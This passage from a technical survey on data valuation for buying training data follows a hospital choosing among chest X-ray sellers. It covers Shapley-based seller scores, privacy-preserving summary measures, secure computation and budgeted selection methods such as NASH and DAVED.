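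Mixing the sellers' images can also lose information that affects their ranking. In the three-seller example from the first section, sellers 1 and 2 both cover pneumonia and collapsed lungs, seller 3 covers only fluid around the lung, and each has an exact value of 30. If the three datasets are equally large, DU-Shapley values seller 1 by mixing the images of sellers 2 and 3, and even a random half of that mixture covers all three conditions. Seller 1 adds 60 to the empty sample and nothing to the half or full mixture, so it gets 60/3 = 20. Seller 2 also gets 20, and seller 3 gets its full 30. The values sum to 70 instead of 90, and seller 3 now ranks above the other two instead of tying with them.

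Experiments suggest that this matters less for the order of sellers than for the exact values. *Efficient Decentralized Multi-task Dataset Valuation via Model Merging* (Alipour and Amiri, 2026) compares DU-Shapley, one of its baselines, with exact seller-level values. The sellers differed widely, each holding a different public dataset, such as handwritten digits, cats and dogs, or satellite images. With seven to nine sellers, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.83 to 0.84 for image sellers and 0.70 to 0.72 for text sellers. For nine sellers, this means that DU-Shapley put about three of the 36 pairs of image sellers in the wrong order, and about five of the pairs of text sellers.

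The values themselves can be rough. Garrido-Lucero and colleagues compared DU-Shapley with random sampling, using the same number of trainings for each. With 20 sellers of census records, the mean squared error was 0.0006 for DU-Shapley and 0.004 for sampling. With 20 sellers of bank records, it was 0.004 and 0.06. DU-Shapley was clearly better, but its typical errors, the square roots of its mean squared errors, were about 0.02 and 0.06. If the utility was accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, the 20 values would average at most 0.05, so the typical error on the bank records would be larger than the average value.

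In another test, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues divided three datasets among 100 sellers and adapted KNN Shapley to score whole sellers. On CIFAR-10, they removed the 15% of the data that each method scored as most valuable, then retrained a small neural network. The accuracy was 55% with DU-Shapley, 57% with KNN Shapley and 60% with random removal. Lower is better here, because it means the removed data was more useful. DU-Shapley was also slightly better at finding wrong labels. But its advantage is small, and a buyer with 100 sellers would need about 20,000 trainings to get it, so KNN Shapley is probably the better first choice.

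### When there are many sellers

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, studied what happens to one seller's value as more and more sellers join the market. They assume that the other sellers are independent draws from one population, and that utility is a smooth function of the average embedding of a group's data. The value of seller $i$ is then approximately

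$$\phi_i \approx \frac{n_i}{\bar{n}}\, c_i\, \frac{H_{M-1}}{M}, \qquad H_{M-1} = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{M-1}$$

Here $n_i$ is seller $i$'s number of images and $\bar{n}$ is the average number per seller. The factor $c_i$ measures how much the seller's average embedding differs from the population's in a direction that raises utility. Seller $i$'s data makes up roughly $n_i/(k\bar{n})$ of a group with $k$ other sellers, so its influence falls as $1/k$, and averaging over group sizes gives the sum $H_{M-1}$.

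With many sellers, the seller-level value is proportional to the amount of data, much like the sum of point scores. A seller whose data is exactly typical has a $c_i$ of zero, and its value is too small for the formula to capture. Under the formula, 50 images and 5,000 images with the same average embedding are equally useful on their own, which is a poor description of how most models learn.

The analysis also shows that estimates must be precise, because a seller's value shrinks roughly as $(\log M)/M$. For 1,000 sellers of average size with a $c_i$ of 1, that value is about 0.007, so an estimate with an error of 0.01 would be useless for ranking them. Under the same assumptions, Tamine and colleagues prove that DU-Shapley's error becomes negligible compared with the value as the number of sellers grows.

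The approximation improves slowly, however. Its error is of order $1/M$, but its relative error falls only as $1/\log M$, so halving the relative error requires squaring the number of sellers. Tamine and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic data with 50 to 3,500 sellers, and three estimators, including DU-Shapley, moved closer to it as the number of sellers grew. The test used a utility designed to satisfy their assumptions and did not involve a trained model. The formula is not a suitable shortcut for a hospital with twelve sellers.

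### Matching the aggregation to the use

The table assumes that the hospital uses its own labelled query set throughout.

| What the hospital wants to know | Score to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which one seller to buy from | The KNN utility of each seller's data, or each seller's transport distance | The distance ignores how many images a seller has |
| Which sellers add most to a combined dataset | The seller-level Shapley value: exact for nearest neighbours, DU-Shapley for a model that needs training | It changes when other sellers merge or split |
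| How to share a payment among contributors | The sum of pooled KNN Shapley values | It rewards volume, including some irrelevant images |
| Whose images are best when paying per image | The mean of pooled KNN Shapley values | It penalises large collections of mixed quality |
| Whose data would correct an imbalance in the pool | The mean of pooled LAVA scores | It depends on who else is in the pool |

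## Ranking sellers who keep their data private

KNN Shapley and LAVA both need the sellers' embeddings and labels, which many sellers will refuse to share before a sale. The hospital can still rank these sellers if each one sends a few summary statistics, or if the two sides use cryptography to compute a score without showing each other their data.

### Sending a query instead of the data

Lu, Amiri and Raskar designed a protocol in which the images never leave their owners. It has four steps:

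1. The hospital passes its 100 X-rays through CLIP and gets 100 embeddings of 512 numbers each.
2. It runs a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The first ten directions form a matrix $Q$ with 10 rows and 512 columns, and the hospital sends this matrix to every seller.
3. Each seller embeds its own images with the same network and computes $QC$, where $C = X^\top X$ and $X$ is the table of the seller's embeddings, with one row per image.
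4. The seller returns $QC$, or a few numbers that it derives from $QC$, and the hospital compares the answer with the same figures for its own X-rays.

The query holds 5,120 numbers, or about 20 kilobytes. A seller with 5,000 embeddings needs about 50 million multiplications to answer it, which takes an ordinary laptop well under a second. The method requires no model training. Lu, Amiri and Raskar chose ten directions because the first few captured most of the variance in their datasets.

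Apart from centring and scaling, $C$ is the covariance matrix of the seller's embeddings. Row $i$ of $QC$ describes how the seller's images vary along the hospital's direction $i$. The length of the row, $\lambda_i$, is at least as large as the variance in that direction, and equals it if the direction is also a principal direction of the seller's data.

### Eight measures

A relevance measure compares the seller's figures with the hospital's own. A diversity measure looks for variety, because 1,000 X-rays of 1,000 patients usually teach a model more than 1,000 X-rays of one patient. Lu, Amiri and Raskar tested four of each:

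| Measure | Type | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Relevance | $-\lVert a - b \rVert$ |
| Cosine | Relevance | $a \cdot b \,/\, (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$ |
| Correlation | Relevance | Cosine, after subtracting from $a$ and $b$ their own averages |
| Overlap | Relevance | $\left(\prod_i \min(\lambda_i^B, \lambda_i^S) / \max(\lambda_i^B, \lambda_i^S)\right)^{1/10}$ |
| Volume | Diversity | $\log \det V$ |
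| Vendi score | Diversity | $\exp\left(-\sum_i e_i \log e_i\right)$ |
| Dispersion | Diversity | $\left(\prod_i v_i\right)^{1/10}$ |
| Difference | Diversity | $\left(\prod_i \lvert \lambda_i^B - \lambda_i^S \rvert / \max(\lambda_i^B, \lambda_i^S)\right)^{1/10}$ |

The superscripts $B$ and $S$ stand for buyer and seller. The vectors $a$ and $b$ are the averages of the ten rows of $QC$ for the buyer and the seller. Lu, Amiri and Raskar call them mean vectors, although they are not the average embeddings of the images. $V = QCQ^\top$ is a 10 by 10 matrix whose diagonal holds the seller's variances $v_i$ along the ten directions. The $e_i$ are its eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1. Their published formulas for volume and the Vendi score have $QC$ where the table has $V$, but $QC$ is 10 by 512 and has no determinant, so they presumably meant $V$.

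The Vendi score measures the effective number of directions in which the data varies. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 10 if it spreads evenly over all ten. Volume is at most ten times the logarithm of dispersion, and it reaches this limit when the seller's data is uncorrelated along the hospital's directions. Correlation lowers the volume but leaves the dispersion unchanged.

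### Five sellers in two dimensions

Amiri, Berdoz and Raskar, in *Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation* (2023), introduced overlap and difference and illustrated them with five sellers whose data has only two features. Without the small correlations in their version, the numbers are easy to work out by hand. Suppose the hospital's data has a variance of 1 along its first direction and 0.25 along its second:

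| Seller | Variances | Overlap | Difference | Volume | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.20 | −2.00 | 1.51 |
| B | 0.1 and 2 | 0.11 | 0.89 | −1.61 | 1.21 |
| C | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 | 2.00 |
| D | 1 and 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.39 | 1.65 |
| E | 50 and 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 7.82 | 2.00 |

For seller A, the smaller variance divided by the larger is 0.9/1 = 0.9 in the first direction and 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 in the second. The overlap is the square root of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.73. The volume is the natural logarithm of 0.9 × 0.15, or −2.00.

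Seller D matches the hospital exactly. Seller C has the same volume as D but only half the overlap, because it spreads its variance differently. Seller E has by far the largest volume, so a hospital that looked only at volume would choose it, even though its data is nothing like the hospital's. If D's two features had a covariance of 0.4, the determinant would fall from 0.25 to 0.09 and the volume to −2.41, while the dispersion would stay at 0.5.

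Overlap and difference never add up to more than 1, because the two ratios sum to exactly 1 in each direction and a geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average. A seller with a high overlap must therefore have a low difference. The difference also falls to zero if the seller matches the buyer in just one direction, however much they differ in the other nine.

### Where the measures came from

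In 2021, Xu, Foo, Low and others proposed valuing a dataset by its volume, without a query set. Amiri and colleagues objected that this volume is the same for every buyer, so a varied collection of animal photographs would score well even for a buyer of chest X-rays. They also objected that a seller could raise the volume by adding random noise. To address both problems, they measured both diversity and relevance against the buyer's own data.

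In this version of the protocol, the buyer sends the seller its principal directions but not its variances. Both sides then send their variances to a broker, who computes overlap and difference. The seller doesn't know which variances would match the buyer's, so it would have difficulty faking them.

Amiri and colleagues suggest aiming for values near 0.5 on both measures, which would favour seller C. They also say that a buyer with little data of its own should prefer relevance, because a model needs more examples to learn from more varied data. The hospital, with 100 X-rays, is such a buyer. Their experiments trained no models, but checked that the measures behave as expected. When the buyer had handwritten digits from 0 to 4, relevance fell as the sellers' digits overlapped less with the buyer's, and images of clothing scored lower still.

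### Finding the matching seller

Lu, Amiri and Raskar tested whether the measures ranked first the seller whose data came from the same source as the buyer's. They used 20 image datasets, including handwritten digits, everyday photographs and medical scans, and gave each seller 10,000 images from one of them. The buyer had 100 images from one dataset. They averaged the matching seller's rank over ten random trials. A perfect measure would give an average rank of 1, and guessing would give 10.5.

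| Measure | Average rank of matching seller | Standard deviation | Average DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| L2 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Cosine | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Correlation | 1.34 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| Dispersion | 2.73 | 2.87 | 0.80 |
| Vendi score | 3.38 | 2.87 | 0.69 |
| Volume | 3.64 | 5.28 | 0.79 |
| Difference | 19.47 | 1.04 | 0.23 |

DCG, or discounted cumulative gain, is a standard measure of how well search results are ranked. Here it is 1 if the matching seller comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, and less further down.

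The four relevance measures did about equally well, with gaps between them that were small compared with the spread of the results. Volume had a worse average rank than the Vendi score but a better DCG, because it usually put the matching seller first but sometimes ranked that seller far down the list.

The poor result for difference follows from its formula, which gives the lowest score to the seller that most resembles the buyer. If the list of 20 sellers were read from the bottom up, the average rank would be about 1.5. Lu, Amiri and Raskar conclude that difference is roughly the inverse of overlap and adds little to it.

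The averages mix easy comparisons, such as chest X-rays against photographs of clothing, with harder ones, such as ImageNet against a later collection built to resemble it. The hospital faces only the harder kind, because all twelve of its sellers offer chest X-rays. High scores on the test also reflect similarity, which is not the same as usefulness. Volume did worse than the relevance measures on this test, but it had the highest average correlation with test accuracy.

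Lu, Amiri and Raskar also varied each seller's data from 10 to 50,000 images. Every measure except volume settled after about 1,000, so relevance is about the same for a seller with 1,000 X-rays as for one with 50,000. Volume may have kept rising partly because the published formula for $C$ adds up the images without dividing by their number. Under that formula, doubling a dataset adds $10 \log 2$, or about 6.9, to its volume even if the new images are no more varied than the old ones.

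They recommend cosine or overlap for relevance and volume for diversity. The hospital could use overlap to drop sellers whose images don't resemble its own, then use volume to compare the rest. This order would remove a seller like E before its volume could mislead anybody.

### Damaged images

Lu, Amiri and Raskar repeated the exercise with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs that researchers damaged in 19 ways, such as blurring, compression and changes in brightness. Each type of damage comes in five levels of severity. The buyer had 100 undamaged photographs, and each seller had 10,000 with one type of damage. As the damage got worse, the difference measure rose and the other seven fell. Changes in brightness and saturation lowered the scores gradually, while heavy random noise and a glass-like blur lowered them much more.

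These results partly ease the worry that a seller could add noise to make its data look more diverse. Amiri and colleagues found that images of pure noise had the largest difference of all the data they tried, and here too, difference rose as the images were damaged more. But volume fell, probably because CLIP gives badly damaged photographs similar embeddings even though their pixels vary widely. A hospital that measured volume on raw pixels could not count on the same protection.

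Wrong labels do not change any of the scores, because the measures use only embeddings.

### What the summaries can leak

Lu, Amiri and Raskar acknowledge that the protocol has no formal privacy guarantee. They expect exchanging summaries to stop a buyer from reconstructing the images, but they did not test this. Two calculations suggest that sellers should be careful.

If a seller returns all of $QC$, each query reveals ten of the 512 dimensions of $C$. A buyer who sent 52 queries with different directions could work out all of $C$, which would show how the seller's embedding features vary together but not the individual images.

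Updating a dataset is riskier. Suppose the hospital sends the same query before and after a seller adds one X-ray with embedding $x$. By the published formula, $C$ grows by $xx^\top$, so the answer changes by $(Qx)x^\top$. Every nonzero row of the change is a multiple of $x$, so the hospital would learn the embedding of the new patient's X-ray up to a scale factor.

Differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide the effect of any one record, would prevent this with some loss of accuracy. Lu, Amiri and Raskar mention it as a possible extension. A seller could also limit the number of queries, or return only the final score. The buyer's data needs protection too, since the ten directions describe it. The buyer can hide the real directions among false ones, which also help to catch sellers who misreport.

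Other approaches ask the two sides to reveal different things:

| Approach | What the seller reveals | What the buyer reveals | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary measures | Summary statistics | Ten directions | None needed |
| Previews | Some actual examples | Nothing | None needed |
| Federated trial runs | Model updates and disguised embeddings | Disguised embeddings | A trusted platform |
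| Secure computation | The score | The score | Depends on the method |

### Comparing previews

Many marketplaces already let buyers see a sample. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Distribution Valuation*, ask how a buyer should compare several samples when it wants to know about the full datasets behind them. They use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a distance between two sets of data. It needs a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two examples. If $\bar{k}(D, D^*)$ is the average similarity between a preview $D$ and the buyer's query set $D^*$, then

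$$\text{MMD}(D, D^*)^2 = \bar{k}(D, D) - 2\,\bar{k}(D, D^*) + \bar{k}(D^*, D^*)$$

The MMD is zero when the two sets are identical, and a seller's value is the negative of its MMD. KAIROS uses similar averages to score individual examples.

Xu and colleagues assume that a share $1-\varepsilon$ of each seller's data comes from the distribution the buyer wants and a share $\varepsilon$ from some other distribution. The seller's value is then exactly $-\varepsilon$ times the distance between the two distributions. If two sellers mix the chest X-rays a buyer wants with the same kind of knee X-ray, the seller with 20% knee X-rays loses twice as much value as the one with 10%.

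They also prove when a buyer can trust a difference between two previews. If the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1, the gap in the sellers' scores must be larger than

$$\Delta = 2\left(b + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m'}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{m^*}}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $m'$ are the sizes of the two previews, $m^*$ is the size of the query set, and $b$ is an allowance that grows with the confidence the buyer wants. With 100 examples in each set and 95% confidence, $b$ is 0.42 and $\Delta$ is 1.64. But the MMD cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41), so no gap could meet the condition. With 10,000 examples in each set, $\Delta$ falls to 0.16. The hospital therefore gets no guarantee from its 100 X-rays, though the ranking may still be right, since the bound allows for the worst case.

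In experiments on tasks such as detecting network intrusions and credit card fraud, an MMD-based method did better than four leading alternatives in three of four classification settings. The computation it needs grows with the square of the preview size, but for twelve previews of 100 embeddings, the hospital would need only about 250,000 similarity calculations.

A buyer without a query set can use an equal mixture of all the sellers' data as the reference. Xu and colleagues justify equal weights as the safest choice in the worst case. An equal mixture would be risky for the hospital, though. If most sellers have mainly images of healthy chests, the mixture will too, and the method would give a lower score to a seller with many COVID-19 cases.

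A preview also gives away real examples, and the method assumes that the seller chose them at random.

### Predicting accuracy from trial runs

Kang, Just and others used optimal transport to predict how well a model would perform if trained on data that the buyer has seen only in part. They estimated the model's accuracy from the transport distance between a mix of samples and the query set, then used a scaling rule to extend the prediction to larger purchases. But the method needs a public sample from every seller.

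Li and colleagues adapted it for sellers who keep even their samples private. Their marketplace uses federated learning, in which each seller trains a copy of a model on its own computers and sends only the updated model to a platform, which combines the copies. The buyer ends up with a trained model instead of the data. The process has three stages:

1. Each seller sets aside a small pilot set. The platform runs short federated trainings on different mixes of the pilot sets, and the buyer tests each resulting model on its query set.
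2. The platform calculates the transport distance from each mix to the query set and fits a formula that predicts accuracy from the distance.
3. The platform uses the formula to find the best mix of sellers and predicts its accuracy at full size.

The distance has to be measured on the sellers' combined data. Li and colleagues tested three sellers who each held different classes, and the average of the sellers' separate distances predicted the final accuracy poorly. The distance measured on the combined data tracked it well, because together the sellers covered every class.

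For the last stage, the rule assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of data. If trial runs at sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$ give accuracies $V_1$ and $V_2$, the prediction for size $N$ is

$$V(N) = V_1 + (V_2 - V_1)\,\frac{\log(N/N_1)}{\log(N_2/N_1)}$$

Li and colleagues' printed formula has an error that would make it predict zero accuracy at size $N_1$. The corrected formula predicts that a mix that reaches 60% accuracy with 4,000 examples and 66% with 8,000 will reach about 71% with 15,000.

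Li and colleagues fitted their formula on 70% of the mixes they tried and tested it on the rest. It explained 97% of the variation in accuracy in the mixes used for fitting and 74% in the others. Their predictions of accuracy at 15,000 examples, based on runs with 4,000 and 8,000, had a correlation of about 0.88 with the true accuracy. These are good results, but all the experiments had only three sellers. The distance also predicted accuracy poorly when the platform combined the models by simple averaging, the most common algorithm, and much better with FedProx, an algorithm designed for sellers with dissimilar data.

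To calculate the distance privately, each party takes the same set of random points, moves its embeddings part of the way towards them and sends the results to the platform. If everybody moves halfway, the platform doubles the distance it measures. On CIFAR-10 this gave 32.88 for a seller whose true distance was 27.46, and 572.01 for one whose true distance was 571.73. The error is tiny for the distant seller but about 20% for the close one, which could matter when several good sellers compete. The method was 15 times as fast as an earlier one, FedWad, which cannot handle combinations of sellers.

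The disguise is also weaker than it looks. The published proof that the error shrinks as the number of random points grows relies on every embedding moving by nearly the same amount. If they did, anyone who knew the random points could subtract the shift and recover the embeddings. Sellers therefore have to trust the platform, as Li and colleagues assume.

### Computing a score in secret

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from private inputs without revealing anything else. Each party splits every number into random-looking parts that add up to it and gives the parts to different participants. For example, 7 might become 52 and −45, and neither part alone reveals anything about the 7. The participants do the arithmetic on the parts and combine the results only at the end.

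*Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* applies this to KNN Shapley. The participants calculate the distances, sort them and run the usual recursion, all on split numbers. Apart from rounding, the scores should match those of ordinary KNN Shapley, so they are no better or worse as a guide.

The calculation takes much longer, because sorting hidden numbers requires a lot of communication. In a simulation with three sellers, each treated as one player, and 100 query records, it took 0.11 minutes for 256 records, 6.67 minutes for 4,096 and 202 minutes for 65,536. The largest case took 43 minutes with logistic regression instead of nearest neighbours, and 459 minutes with a small neural network.

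The hospital has about as much data as the largest case, but its twelve sellers form 4,095 groups instead of seven. At the same time per group, the calculation would take about 80 days, unless the protocol reused the sorted distances. X-ray embeddings are also longer than the simulated records. If the hospital only wants to know which single seller is best, it can compute the nearest-neighbour utility of each seller's data, which takes twelve calculations.

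The system also checks that a seller scores the same data that it later sells. The seller publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of its dataset, in advance, and the secure calculation checks the data against it. For a logistic regression score on 65,536 records, the calculation took 208 minutes when it checked all the data, but about four seconds when it checked a random sample large enough to catch, with 95% probability, a seller who had altered 5% of the data. The system assumes that the buyer is honest.

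SecDVA, from Wang and colleagues, is for a buyer who already has a neural network and wants to improve it. The seller's data, the buyer's query set and the buyer's network all stay private. Instead of training the network under these privacy constraints, SecDVA uses a linear approximation to estimate how the network's parameters would change if it trained on the seller's data and, separately, on the buyer's. The score depends on how far the first change points in the direction of the second. A third party, such as the marketplace, supplies random numbers for the calculation and must not collude with either side.

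Wang and colleagues tested the scores without encryption, on photographs, sketches and other kinds of image. The scores' correlation with the team's measure of true value was between 0.83 and 0.97, while the competing methods were often inconsistent and sometimes had negative correlations. However, each correlation covers only five or six datasets, and that measure was a distance between tasks instead of the accuracy of a trained model.

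In a test on a small image network, updating only one layer, the encrypted version took 8,572 seconds (nearly two and a half hours) and sent 6,674 gigabytes of data between the parties over a simulated connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer alone would take almost 15 hours. The estimated parameter changes were close to the unencrypted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.93.

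Wang and colleagues describe this as the time needed to assess one batch of data, and their default batch has 32 images. If every batch took the same time, assessing a single seller with 5,000 X-rays would take about two weeks. Because secure computation is this slow, the hospital should first use summary measures to cut its list to two or three sellers, then use secure computation only on those.

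## Choosing which data to buy within a budget

The hospital can afford two or three collections, and the best purchase is the group that works best together. Twelve sellers form only 66 pairs and 220 trios. If the hospital has already computed the nearest-neighbour utility of every group, it can rule out the groups it cannot afford and buy the remaining one with the highest utility.

The problem gets much harder if sellers offer single images. The number of ways to choose 100 images from 60,000 has 320 digits. The usual shortcut is to score every image and buy the highest-scoring ones first until the money runs out.

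### Why the highest-scoring images can be a bad purchase

Suppose one seller has an excellent pneumonia X-ray and another seller has a copy of it. The two images have the same Shapley value, so a buyer who buys images in order of value will buy both, although the second adds nothing. Near-copies cause the same waste, as do groups of similar images, which can fill the top of the ranking and leave the buyer with no images of a rarer condition.

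In *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the failure by showing that Shapley and Banzhaf values are the coefficients of a regression that predicts a group's utility as a constant plus the sum of its members' scores. The sum has no term for overlap between members' data, so a buyer who chooses by score in effect assumes there is none.

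Chi and colleagues measure overlap by the curvature of the utility function, which compares what a player adds to everybody else with what it is worth alone:

$$c = 1 - \min_i \frac{v(D) - v(D\setminus\{i\})}{v(\{i\})}$$

If extra data never lowers the utility and brings diminishing returns, the $k$ highest-scoring players have at least $(1-c)^2$ times the utility of the best group of $k$, where $c$ is the curvature of the utility. The guarantee is 81% of the best utility at a curvature of 0.1, but only 25% at 0.5. In the three-seller example from the first section, seller 1 is worth 60 alone but adds nothing to sellers 2 and 3, so $c$ is 1 and the guarantee is zero. A single duplicate can have the same effect in a pool of 60,000 images, because $c$ depends on the worst case among all players. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them, as Chi and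 colleagues acknowledge.

They also measured how much buyers lose in practice by computing the best possible order of purchase exactly, which is feasible only for very small datasets because it requires the utility of every subset. On eight datasets, the accuracy of the best existing method, averaged over all purchase sizes, fell short of this optimum by 8% to 24%. On one of the eight, the best existing method was random selection.

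Wang and colleagues, who devised the three-seller example, asked when buying by Shapley value does work. They proved that Shapley values alone can be no better than guessing, because the calculation discards so much information. Twelve sellers form 4,095 groups, and the Shapley formula reduces the utilities of those groups to 12 numbers, so many different utility functions produce the same 12 values. For any set of values and any two groups, they construct two utility functions that both produce those values, one under which the first group is better and another under which it is worse. The result also covers leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

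Real models do not produce arbitrary utility functions, and Wang and colleagues identify a common situation in which choosing by Shapley value is optimal. If a pool contains $k$ clean images and some bad ones, and replacing a bad image with a clean one never lowers the utility, then the $k$ images with the highest Shapley values are the best possible purchase of that size. The theorem does not cover smaller purchases, where the buyer must choose among the clean images, or larger ones, where the buyer must choose among the bad ones.

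Wang and colleagues flipped some of the labels in several datasets, trained logistic regression models on the points with the highest Data Shapley values, and compared the results with 50,000 random subsets of the same size. With no flipped labels, the high-scoring points were about as good as an average random subset, and much worse than the best one. With many flipped labels, they matched or beat the best random subset. Wang and colleagues used the same validation examples to compute the values and to judge the purchases, which should have favoured Data Shapley and makes its poor results on clean data more convincing.

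Buying the top-scoring images should therefore help the hospital avoid careless labels. If all twelve sellers label carefully, it may be no better than buying at random.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the shortcut is optimal for every purchase size if the utility has the form $v(S) = f(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i)$, where each point has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ never decreases. A buyer who has estimated Shapley values by sampling can check how close the utility is to this form by fitting such a formula to the utilities already computed. In tests on 200 versions of each dataset, with different shares of flipped labels, purchases were good when the fit was close but varied widely in quality when it was poor. The check is less reliable for comparing datasets from different domains.

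### Scoring for each query image separately

Some classifiers have a utility of this form when there is only one query image. For instance, if each training image casts a weighted vote on that image, the classifier is right whenever the votes for the correct label outweigh the rest. Accuracy over 100 query images generally does not have this form, because a training image can have a large weight for one query image and none for another. An ordinary Shapley score hides these differences by averaging over the query images.

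NASH, a method from *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keeps them. It needs the value of every training image for every query image, a table that the hospital already has if it has run KNN Shapley. NASH adds up the values of the purchased images separately for each query image, and then combines the totals with a function that levels off:

$$\max_{M}\ \sum_{q} -\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} s_{iq}\Big)$$

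Here $M$ is the set of images to buy, $s_{iq}$ is the value of image $i$ for query image $q$, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the benefit levels off. The buyer starts with no images and repeatedly adds the one that raises this number the most.

Suppose there are two query X-rays, one of pneumonia and one of a collapsed lung, and the hospital can buy two of three images:

| Image | Value for the pneumonia query | Value for the collapsed-lung query | Average |
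|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-ray | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Copy of it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Collapsed-lung X-ray | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

A buyer who uses the average buys the pneumonia X-ray and its copy. With $\lambda = 1$, NASH also picks the pneumonia X-ray first, which brings the objective to −1.61. Adding the copy would raise the objective to −1.37, but adding the collapsed-lung X-ray raises it to −1.28, so NASH picks the collapsed-lung X-ray next.

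The curve levels off to reflect how accuracy grows. A model usually gives the right answer for a query image once the total value of its training images passes some threshold. The buyer does not know the threshold for each query image, but raising the total makes it more likely that the model has passed it, by a smaller amount each time. The exponential curve comes from studies of how accuracy grows with the amount of training data, and it did better than a power law, a logarithm or a plain sum.

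The supporting theory assumes that a training image either always helps with a given query image or always hurts. On a dataset of wind measurements, about one in 4,000 contributions broke this rule for the median training point. The rate among nonzero contributions is probably much higher, because the count includes contributions of zero, which cannot break the rule and are probably the large majority.

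NASH beat both random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every purchase size in the main experiments. These covered logistic regression on three small datasets, regression on two others, and fine-tuning two language models on tasks such as judging film reviews. When some of the labels were wrong, Data Shapley improved relative to random selection, as Wang and colleagues had found, but NASH still beat it. NASH also improved purchases based on Banzhaf values. The results changed little over a wide range of $\lambda$.

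The hospital should be cautious about these results because the graphs show accuracy on the validation examples, apparently the same ones that NASH used for scoring. The small-dataset tests had 2,000 validation examples and only 200 training points, which left little room for overfitting. The hospital would have more room for it, with 100 query images and 60,000 images to choose from.

Once the values are available, selecting the data takes little extra computation. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training points with 5,000 validation examples took 53 seconds. If no value is negative, adding one point at a time achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible gain in the objective. Negative values break this guarantee, but on the wind data the objective nearly met the theory's requirements after the lowest-scoring 20% of points were removed. A buyer can also remove the lowest-scoring points before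 running NASH.

Chi and colleagues offer a simpler method that does not use Shapley values. A training image covers a query image if the two have the same label and their distance is below a cut-off. The buyer keeps adding whichever image covers the most query images not yet covered. To set the cut-off, the buyer trains models on random subsets and picks the value at which coverage best predicts the models' accuracy. In one comparison, coverage predicted the utility of a subset with a mean squared error of 0.019, against 0.089 for the best formula that adds up scores.

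The method helped most with small purchases. On images of handwritten digits, it reached 80% accuracy with 25 examples, while the other methods needed nearly twice as many. With 500 examples, it averaged 82.8% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 82.1% for the next best method. Random selection came second on three of those datasets. A buyer who can afford a large share of the available data has less to gain from choosing carefully.

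### Buying for unlabelled queries with DAVED

NASH and the coverage method need labels for both the query images and the sellers' images. DAVED needs no labels until the buyer has chosen which images to buy. Lu, Huang and colleagues designed it for buyers such as a patient who wants a diagnosis from one chest X-ray and has a fixed budget for buying other people's X-rays.

The method comes from experimental design, a branch of statistics that plans which measurements to take before anybody takes them. It assumes that the label $y$ is a linear function of the embedding $x$ plus random noise, $y = \theta^\top x + \varepsilon$. The buyer will estimate the coefficients $\theta$ by least squares from the purchased points $S$. For a query $x_0$, the expected squared error of the prediction is then

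$$\sigma^2\, x_0^\top \Big(\sum_{j \in S} x_j x_j^\top\Big)^{-1} x_0 \;+\; \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The buyer can do nothing about the last term, so DAVED tries to make the first one small, averaged over the buyer's queries. The sum in brackets is the information matrix. It is large in directions where the purchased points are far from zero, and its inverse is small there, so the error is low for queries that point the same way.

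The formula doesn't use labels, so a seller could keep its labels secret until the sale. However, this also means DAVED cannot detect wrong labels.

### Three points, worked by hand

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the noise variance is 1, and the query is $(1,1)$. The sellers offer $a = (2,0)$, $b = (0,2)$ and $c = (1,1)$, and the buyer can afford two. One simple way to score a point is to square its dot product with the query. For $a$ this gives $(2 \times 1 + 0 \times 1)^2 = 4$. The other two points also score 4, so the buyer can't use these scores to choose between pairs.

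The error formula does distinguish them. If the buyer chooses $a$ and $b$, the information matrix has 4 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere, so the error term is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If the buyer chooses $c$ with either of the others, the term is 1.

Although $c$ is identical to the query, its label is a single noisy measurement of the quantity the buyer wants, with variance 1. The label of $a$ is twice the first coefficient plus noise, so halving it gives that coefficient with a variance of only 1/4, and $b$ does the same for the second. Adding $a$ to $c$ does not help, because the buyer then knows more about the first coefficient but no more about the sum of the two coefficients.

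### How the algorithm works

Finding the best set of points exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve large cases in a reasonable time. DAVED instead gives every seller point a weight and improves the weights step by step, using an optimisation procedure called Frank-Wolfe:

1. Give all points equal weight and compute $P$, the inverse of the weighted information matrix.
2. For each point $j$ with price $c_j$, compute the gain per unit of money, $g_j/c_j$, where $g_j$ is the average of $(x_i^\top P x_j)^2$ over the queries $x_i$.
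3. Take the point with the highest ratio. Multiply all the weights by $1-\alpha$, then add $\alpha$ to the weight of that point. Choose the $\alpha$ that lowers the error term most.
4. Update $P$ and return to step 2. Lu, Huang and colleagues recommend two to five times as many rounds as there are points to buy.
5. Draw points at random in proportion to their weights until the budget runs out.

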